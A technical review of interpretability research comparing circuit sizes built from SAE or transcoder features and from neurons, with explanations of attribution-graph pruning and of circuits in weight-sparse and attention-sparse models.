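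In both the 86-node and the 223-node circuit, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the clause's last word, where a third group promotes the matching verb form. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the subject's number until the end of the phrase.

Circuits for different tasks can share features, so adding their sizes can count the same feature more than once. Marks and colleagues found that in Pythia-70M, the circuit for agreement after a relative clause shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for agreement after a prepositional phrase.

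### Removing the error nodes

An error node counts as one node but holds a whole activation vector (512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B), while a neuron holds one number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, and repeated the test without error nodes.

Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did moderate damage. Also removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports the same problem in Gemma-2-2B, where ablating the residual error nodes in the relative-clause circuit completely destroyed performance.

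It makes sense that the residual stream errors matter most. An MLP layer's output is only one contribution to the residual stream, but later layers read everything from that stream, so they all lose whatever the residual stream's SAE misses. The totals of 100 and 500 nodes are therefore numbers of features that can do the task only together with some large, unexplained vectors.

### Circuits for a profession classifier

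Features are also easier for people to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of individual features and neurons in Pythia-70M from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6. The features that mattered most for agreement after a relative clause averaged 62.3, compared with 30.2 for the corresponding neurons.

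To test whether this is useful in practice, Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The circuit for the Pythia-70M classifier has 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to a person's profession. Most of the 55 detected gendered names or pronouns.

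They ablated these 55 features and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating 43 of the circuit's 46 features raised accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, and retraining the classifier's last step then raised it to 95.0%. Ablating random features had almost no effect. In Pythia-70M, ablating 55 neurons chosen with the help of the balanced data raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

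This is stronger evidence for features than the small node counts are, because the researchers predicted what removing each feature would do and the predictions held up. Because biographies follow no template, they summed each feature's scores over positions and counted it once, so the 67 features should not be compared with the 86 nodes of the agreement circuit.

### Small circuits in the model's own neurons

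Arora and colleagues argue that neuron circuits looked large because researchers had counted the wrong neurons and used poor methods to score them. Marks and colleagues, in their comparison, count any single number in the residual stream or in the output of an attention or MLP layer as a "neuron". An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 values, and its last matrix then mixes them into 4,096 outputs. If one of the 14,336 values is important, its effect spreads over nearly all the outputs, so a circuit made of outputs needs many of them to capture it. This would explain why circuits made from the 14,336 values are about 100 times smaller. Haider and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, where they could remove a much larger share of the values inside an MLP layer than of its outputs.

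Circuits made from these inner values were still somewhat larger than feature circuits when selected with the same kind of scores that Marks and colleagues used. Arora and colleagues eliminated this difference with a scoring method called RelP, which calculates gradients in a simplified copy of the model that is linear around the current prompt. For example, the copy treats each head's attention pattern as fixed, so the gradient covers what the head copies but not where it attends. A neuron's score is the change in its value between the two prompts multiplied by this gradient. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. The researchers used the simplified copy only for scoring and tested the circuits in the original model.

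Their tests used the same four agreement tasks, with 300 pairs of prompts for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. About 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position, so the circuit contains less than 0.05% of them. Feature circuits from SAEs on the MLP outputs were about the same size.

The comparison is fair because it uses one model, one set of tasks and one measure. Comparing the 200 neurons in Llama with the 500 nodes in Gemma-2-2B would be unfair, since those numbers also differ in the model, the scoring method and the faithfulness reached. But the result covers only part of the model, because the nodes in this test are MLP neurons and all the attention heads keep running uncounted. The IOI circuit instead counts 26 attention heads and leaves 12 MLP layers running uncounted.

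A circuit with few neurons can still have so many edges that it is no easier to read than the circuits of heads and layers it was meant to improve on. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them, and removed the weakest edges. They had to keep about 100,000 to get above 80% faithfulness. They describe this as 10% of the possible edges, but it is 20% of 500,000.

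Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, except for 12 neurons that they excluded by hand from all such circuits. This left a circuit of 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. No one has claimed that the 23 neurons are enough to produce the answer.

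Changing the activation of just one of the 23 neurons made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. The researchers still consider a reasonably complete neuron circuit too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Are features and neurons different units?

If features and neurons give circuits of similar size, they may be partly the same thing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this for transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can replace the layer's computation.

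Each transcoder feature has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. An MLP neuron has approximately the same two things once its positive and negative activations are treated as separate units. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if both of its directions closely match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

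In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were rare in early layers but common in late ones. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they made up 5.9% of all features in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest. They were active more than ten times as often as other features, so they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in circuits for single prompts for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%. Many of the nodes in these feature circuits are therefore close to being neurons.

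Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders of five sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and trained each size again from a different random start. They counted how many features had a close match in the second run.

| Features in the transcoder | Found again in a second run | Neuron features | Neuron features found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
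| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

At every transcoder size, about 90% or more of the features that match neurons reappeared in the second run. Only about 9% of the other features reappeared in the smallest transcoder, and about 1% in the largest. These other features also poorly capture how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. They may reflect how a particular transcoder rebuilds the layer's output more than how the layer computes it.

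Neurons may not be able to replace features for every task. A neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron. People find a neuron's strongest activations about as easy to interpret as a feature's, but its weaker activations are more mixed. Features are also much better at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature and the neuron that best detected it. The chosen feature was most active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the chosen neuron in almost none. A circuit for a task that depends on such phrases could need far fewer features than neurons, whereas subject-verb agreement may happen to suit neurons well.

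Which unit does better on a whole layer also depends on the test. Transcoders rebuild the layer's output more accurately than neurons do. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a simple linear correction for their output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder. Without the correction, the neurons did worse.

### What a feature count leaves out

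The number of features a circuit needs depends partly on the size of the dictionary, the set of features that an SAE or transcoder has learned. A larger dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones, which are then counted separately. Relative to the size of the activations, the SAEs for Pythia-70M are eight times as large as those for Gemma-2-2B. The profession classifier circuits have 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B, but this difference doesn't show that Gemma-2-2B needs less for the task.

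Some features are also near-duplicates. In one Gemma transcoder with about 262,000 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons that matched any feature usually matched two. Typically one feature matched the neuron's positive activations and the other its negative ones, but some neurons had an extra copy. A feature circuit could therefore include two or three features where a neuron circuit includes one neuron, without capturing more of the mechanism.

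Even with a fixed dictionary, a circuit's size depends on how researchers select features. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports that learning which features to keep, much as Edge Pruning does for edges, gives smaller circuits than the thresholds of Marks and colleagues and recovers more of the logit difference. The counts of 100 and 500 nodes therefore come from one scoring method applied to particular dictionaries, and a better selection from the same features might need fewer nodes.

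## Attribution graphs for single prompts

An attribution graph explains one prediction on one prompt, whereas most of the circuits described so far explain how a model handles many similar prompts. The graph shows which features are active, how strongly they affect one another, and how they contribute to the next token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the version of the method that later open tools follow. They used it on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, their employer.

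Published sizes for attribution graphs range from a few boxes to millions of edges. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers reduce it in several steps. Much of the range comes from counting at different steps.

### Replacing the MLP layers with features

An ordinary transcoder learns features that can stand in for one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all the layers together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

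a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over k = 1 to ℓ.

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the feature activations at that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the CLT's estimate of the MLP layer's output. W_enc and W_dec are learned weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as for an SAE.

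Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs smaller. Models often strengthen the same piece of information in layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The CLT replaces them all with features in the first layer. But if the model actually builds up its answer step by step, the CLT's graph doesn't show those steps.

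The largest CLT has 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases.

Because a stand-in that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to the original model, the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They add the CLT's errors on that prompt back in as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from every other, and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches the original model's on this prompt, so the match isn't evidence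 that the features work the way the model does.

### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph describes this corrected version. It has four kinds of node:

- a feature node for every active feature at every token position,
- a token node for the embedding of each token in the prompt,
- an error node for what the CLT fails to reconstruct in each MLP layer at each position,
- an output node for each candidate next token.

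A feature that is active at three positions counts as three nodes.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes between the two, including those through attention heads. For example, a source with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 has an edge of 2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold.

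Attention heads are never nodes in this graph, because their effects are part of the edges. A graph like this for the IOI task would not list any of the 26 heads.

### Pruning by influence

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, then divide the edges into each node by their sum. Each edge now gives the share of a node's input that comes from one source. Call the matrix of these shares A.
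2. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its edges. The result is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Read each node's influence on the output nodes from B, giving more weight to more probable tokens. Rank the nodes and keep the top ones that together have about 80% of the total influence.
4. Recalculate the shares and influences for the remaining graph. Score each edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges that make up about 98% of the total score.

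A small made-up graph shows what the 80% refers to. Suppose the output receives an edge of 3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y. X receives 2 from a token and 2 from an error node, and Y receives all its input from the token. The influences are then:

- X: 0.75
- the token: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625
- the error node: 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375
- Y: 0.25

The total is 2, because influence that passes through two nodes on its way to the output counts at both. X and the token have 69% of the total, and adding the error node would bring this to 87.5%. The published pseudocode stops before the running total exceeds the threshold, so it keeps only X and the token and removes Y, even though Y supplies a quarter of the output's input. Keeping 80% of the influence is therefore different from reproducing 80% of the output. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that works against the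 answer also counts as much as one that supports it, unlike in methods that keep only helpful parts.

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to get graphs that were small enough to read but still contained the important paths.

### Sizes before and after pruning

In the largest CLTs, an average of 88 features are active per token in the 18-layer model and 235 in Haiku. The unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. With the default thresholds, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

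As an illustration, a prompt with 20 tokens and 200 active features at each token would give roughly the following sizes.

| Stage | Feature nodes | Edges between them |
|---|---|---|
| All active features | 4,000 | 4 million |
| After pruning | 400 | 8,000 |

The 4,000 nodes form about 8 million pairs. About half can have an edge, because information flows from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token to an earlier one. Removing nine-tenths of the nodes at random, while keeping every edge between the rest, would leave about a hundredth of the edges. Pruning keeps one edge in 500, a fifth as many, so it also removes most of the edges between the surviving nodes.

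The numbers of nodes and edges both grow with prompt length. With 40 tokens instead of 20, the unpruned graph would have 8,000 feature nodes and about 16 million edges, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the edges. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, which gives 340 error nodes for 20 tokens and 680 for 40. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the factors of 10 and 500 also depend on prompt length. For longer prompts, they sometimes build the graph outwards from the output, always adding the most influential nodes next, and stop when it reaches a size they have chosen.

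The node threshold has a large effect on graph size, even for a single short prompt. The table gives the size of the graph at four thresholds for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

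Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors. Going from 70% to 95% makes the graph almost nine times as large and raises completeness by half.

Completeness is calculated from the graph's edges alone, whereas faithfulness is measured by running the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. A completeness of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that the 55 nodes reproduce 70% of the model's behaviour. The replacement score is stricter but is also calculated from the edges. It measures how much of the influence from the tokens to the output travels entirely through features.

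Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs against the original model by ablating single features and measuring the effects on later ones. Across 20 prompts, the influence predicted by the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order.) This supports the graphs' ranking of the influences between features, but it doesn't show that the nodes left after pruning are enough to produce the answer.

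A graph for one prompt is also a poor guide to how many features a whole task needs. Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 features as prominent on two-digit addition in the 18-layer model, and a single sum would involve only some of them.

### Graphs from open tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can build attribution graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library, or on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. They have not agreed on standard settings.

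Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2026) trained small models on five languages to find out whether the languages share features. Birardi and Paulo (*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, 2026) and Patel, Zhang and Hu (*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, 2026) worked on ways to group features automatically in Gemma-2-2B.

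| Study | Features from | Influence kept (nodes) | Edge score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLTs | 80% | 98% |
| Harrasse and colleagues | CLTs | 80%, but 50% in one figure | 95% |
| Birardi and Paulo | A CLT | 80%, then a second selection at 95% | 85% |
| Patel and colleagues | Per-layer transcoders | 70% or 40% | Library default |

At a node threshold of 70%, the graphs of Patel and colleagues had about 585 features, while the acronym graph from the 18-layer model had 27 nodes. One likely reason is that per-layer transcoders repeat a feature in several layers where a CLT has it only once. But the models and prompts also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the transcoders.

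At 40%, the graphs had only 40 to 80 features. Patel and colleagues used these smaller graphs for 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as recalling Texas to find the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 99 of the 100 graphs, at least one feature for the intermediate step survived the pruning. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it. A 40% threshold therefore preserved the main step in almost all of these simple two-step questions, but it may not for more complicated ones.

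Birardi and Paulo write that CLT circuits "still contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts". The graphs they took from Neuronpedia had 600 to 5,000 nodes each, so "thousands" describes only the larger graphs before the final selection. They then kept only the features that together accounted for 95% of the influence, which left 200 to 700 features in most of their experiments.

The upper end of the range may also come from the settings. Birardi and Paulo capped the number of features at 5,000, which is also the largest size they report. If 200 features were active at each token, a prompt of 26 tokens would exceed the cap, and all longer prompts would give graphs of about the same size.

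### Graphs for an image-generating transformer

The most detailed published sizes come from graphs that Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built in *DifFRACT* for FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns random noise into an image in four steps. The model processes the written prompt and the image in two streams that exchange information through attention. The text stream has 512 positions and the image stream has 1,024, far more than the short prompts used with language models have.

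Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step rather than a whole image. This target feature takes the place of the output nodes in a language model's graph. The graphs use per-layer transcoders for the first 16 layers of both streams.

Tracing every active feature would take too long, so they worked backwards from the target and calculated the incoming edges of at most 1,000 features, choosing the most influential first. They assigned the effects of other features to additional error nodes. They then merged nodes for the same feature at different positions, and merged the error nodes within each layer and stream. Finally, they pruned each stream separately, at 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. The table gives the median size at each stage for 51 target features in the image stream and 35 in the text stream.

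| Stage | Nodes, image targets | Edges, image targets | Nodes, text targets | Edges, text targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nodes for each position | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| Positions merged | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| Pruned | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

The method traces at most 1,000 features, so more than 9,000 of the 10,356 nodes in the first row must be error or input nodes rather than features. Most of the drop to 900 comes from merging these. Merging also makes the count depend much less on the number of positions, but opposite effects at different positions can cancel out.

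Pruning then reduces the number of nodes about 2.4-fold, compared with 10-fold in language models. This makes sense because the limit of 1,000 features has already excluded many weak ones. In a test on 30 targets with unchanged pruning thresholds, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 increased the average pruned graph from 317 to 652 nodes. The additional nodes improved the graph's predictions only slightly, raising the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of ablating features from 0.658 to 0.691.

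This method does not prune error nodes, whereas the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues ranks them together with the features. Mazur and colleagues keep them so that the graph shows how much it leaves unexplained. After merging, a target in the highest layer they studied can have up to 60 error nodes, which would be about a fifth of a 310-node graph.

The table below shows where the target feature's input comes from, on average, in the pruned graphs. It excludes constants.

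| Source | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Input nodes | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Left out because the edges were too weak | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Removed by pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

The smaller image graphs are therefore not simpler explanations than the text graphs. Their features account for less than half of the target's input, and nearly a third comes from uninterpretable error nodes. But their features seem reliable. Ablating single features in the original model produced effects whose rank correlation with the predicted effects averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets.

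### What the node count leaves out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there. The largest CLT fails to reconstruct about 11.5% of the MLP outputs in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. Individual prompts can be much worse than these averages. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and it refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

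A graph built from the model's own neurons instead of learned features would avoid this problem only if it included every neuron. It would then have no error and a replacement score of 1, but it would be enormous. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared feature graphs and neuron graphs that kept the same number of nodes per token, between 10 and 100. One widely used family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, while another did not. A graph with few nodes therefore leaves some of the computation unexplained, whether it uses features or neurons.

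Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular positions. For example, an induction head can supply the next word in "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph for Haiku has edges from features for "Sally" at the earlier position to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that position. For a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph shows the letter B reaching the output but not how the model chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes some of their graphs "essentially useless". A graph may have few nodes because attention performed most of the computation.

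The graphs also contain only active features, so they omit features that matter because something has switched them off. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The researchers find these by comparing a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The suppressed features don't count towards the size of the graph for the Jordan prompt.

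### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a pruned graph is hard to read, so the final step is to group similar features into supernodes and draw each group as one box. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, so the three become one box. The box for producing a D in the right place has six features, and the box for producing an A has one.

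Grouping is a matter of judgement. The researchers tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They also picked out the parts of the graph they found most interesting, and chose not to measure whether the diagrams are sufficient. For example, a diagram for an addition problem may omit features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem, even though the model needs them.

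The researchers tested the boxes by changing all the features in one box together. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the 9 to itself. But suppressing those for a final digit of 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would suggest. The researchers often had to push features to negative values, rather than just to zero, to change the output noticeably. They suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

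The number of features in a box depends partly on the size of the dictionary, as in circuits made from SAE features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", expecting to find a feature that promotes this word in general. No feature was active on all 12, and the features became more specific as the CLT got larger.

Patel and colleagues measured how the number of boxes relates to the number of features. They had a language model group the features in 15 graphs that people had annotated, using a short description of each feature.

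| Who grouped the features | Features grouped | Supernodes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Language model, given the top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Language model, given the top 200 features | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Language model, given all features | 207.5 | 8.3 |

These are averages per graph. The language model's largest groupings contained six times as many features as the human groupings but fewer than two additional boxes, because most of the extra features fitted into existing boxes. So a diagram with seven or eight boxes could represent 30 features or 200.

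The larger groups were at least as coherent as the human ones by the researchers' measures. Given a description of a supernode, another language model picked out its member from ten features 93.4% of the time for the largest groupings and 66.6% for the human ones. Part of this difference may arise because the wrong options were ungrouped features, which are probably easier to rule out when nearly everything relevant is already in a group. When the test used samples of text instead, the scores were almost equal, at 83.2% and 81.8%.

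The question about Dallas shows how far apart counts for one prompt can be, even within Gemma-2-2B.

| Features | What the count includes |
|---|---|
| 1,182 | CLT features that Birardi and Paulo kept by influence |
| 458 | Those of the 1,182 that they placed in eight supernodes |
| 42 | Per-layer transcoder features that Patel and colleagues kept at a threshold of 40% |
| 21 | Features that a person placed in five supernodes on Neuronpedia |

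The grouping with 458 features had a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the grouping with 21 features. Birardi and Paulo then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to the same question about cities in each of the other 49 states by suppressing features for the original state and strengthening those for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

This worked for 40 states when the strengthened features came from the larger grouping and for 38 when they came from the smaller one. It never worked with random features, and it worked for at most six states with the most influential features chosen without regard to meaning. The features to suppress always came from the automatic method, so the experiment compares the two groupings only for the strengthened Dallas features. The 21 features chosen by hand changed the answer almost as often as the 458 in the larger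 grouping, although they accounted for much less of the influence in the graph.

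## Circuits in models trained to be sparse

Ordinary training rewards a model only for good predictions, not for having small circuits. Some researchers have changed the training so that the model has fewer connections. A team at OpenAI did this by making the weights sparse, and a team from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Oxford by making attention sparse. Both teams report much smaller circuits than in ordinary models that predict text about equally well.

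### Weight-sparse transformers

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In an ordinary transformer almost all of them are nonzero, so each neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the running sum). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels. The models resemble GPT-2 in design and were trained only on Python code.

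After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

In these circuits, a node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single residual channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron, the one residual channel it reads from and the one it writes to therefore count as three nodes and two edges.

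### Pruning to a fixed loss

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code, such as closing a list with one bracket or two, or deciding whether a variable holds a set or a string. They measured performance by the loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability of the right token. Their usual target was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%. Guessing evenly between two answers gives a loss of 0.69.

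The pruning method resembles Edge Pruning, but it learns which nodes to keep instead of which edges. It mean-ablates all other nodes, replacing their activations with averages over the training data. Gradient descent minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes, and a search then finds the smallest number of nodes that meets the target. The researchers repeated this 256 times for each model and task to find good settings. They also rescaled each circuit's final logits, because the pruned models' probabilities were often poorly calibrated.

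At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicts code about equally well. Gao and colleagues mainly measure size in edges. A dense model has a nonzero weight wherever two nodes can connect, while most of those weights are zero in a sparse model, so part of this difference would exist even if the circuits had the same number of nodes.

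Among sparse models of the same size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights led to smaller circuits and better predictions.

### The circuit for closing a quotation mark

In one task, the code contains a string that opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, and the paper itself describe the circuit as follows:

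1. The token embeddings record single quotes in one residual channel and double quotes in another.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects a quote of either kind. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Each writes its result to a residual channel.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The query at the last token is constant, so the head attends back to the opening quote, skips the tokens in between and copies the type.
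4. The head writes the type to a residual channel, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One breakdown that fits the description and both totals is:

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading into them |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that the MLP layer reads | 2 | 0 |
| Neurons, each reading both channels | 2 | 4 |
| Channels that the neurons write to | 2 | 2 |
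| The same two channels, as the head reads them | 2 | 0 |
| Key, value and query | 3 | 2 |
| Channel that the head writes to | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The query has no edge because it doesn't depend on the input. If this breakdown is right, the nine edges also exclude the weights that turn tokens into channels at the start and channels into logits at the end. OpenAI lists only nine parts for the same circuit because it counts each residual channel once and treats the query and key as a pair.

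The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in the full model, and the circuit uses nine of them. With so few edges, it might be possible to find this circuit by following the weights, without any examples of the task.

The circuit for counting nested brackets looks even smaller, with seven nodes and four edges, but Gao and colleagues reached this count partly by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two values to compensate. The channels they kept have 283 edges in the full model. They left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges. With these channels and neurons included, the circuit would have at least 66 nodes.

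The seven-node version correctly predicts errors in the full model. In the circuit, a head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the full model closes long nested lists with too few brackets, and so do dense models of similar ability.

### Reaching the loss in the wrong way

A circuit that meets the target can do the task, but the model may do the task in a different way. Jacob Drori tested this in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), using sparse models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for a simplified version of IOI. For deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference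 was smaller.

Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. The model presumably has no mechanism for the nonsense task, so the choice of which nodes to remove must have created one.

The count of 10 also depends on the kind of ablation and on normalisation. Drori mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. With mean ablation, the pronoun task took about 100 nodes. Normalisation affects the count because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing most nodes shrinks the stream, so the model scales up whatever is left, and a few weak contributions can then decide the answer. When Drori held the scaling factors at their original values,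 the circuits became much larger at the same loss.

In the simplified IOI task, the model must predict the pronoun that matches the gender of the first of two names. The two names always had opposite genders in the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these 77 gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

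Drori blames the pruning method for this, not the sparse training. Gao and colleagues had partly guarded against the problem by using mean ablation and checking that the model fails without the circuit.

### Sparse attention in existing models

Weight-sparse models have to be trained from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead took finished models and trained them further to use less attention. In an ordinary head, each token position reads at least a little from every earlier one. In their version, each of these links has a switch that is on with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where qᵢ is the query at the reading position, kⱼ is the key at the position it reads from, and σ converts any number into a probability. Training then solves

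minimise Σ σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), subject to loss ≤ τ,

where the sum is the expected number of open links and τ is a limit on the loss for predicting ordinary text. The penalty on links automatically becomes stronger while the loss is below τ and weaker while it is above.

| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the loss, τ | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
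| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the limit. If each token can attend to itself and all earlier tokens, a head has 2,080 possible links in a 64-token text, so 0.22% is about five links per head.

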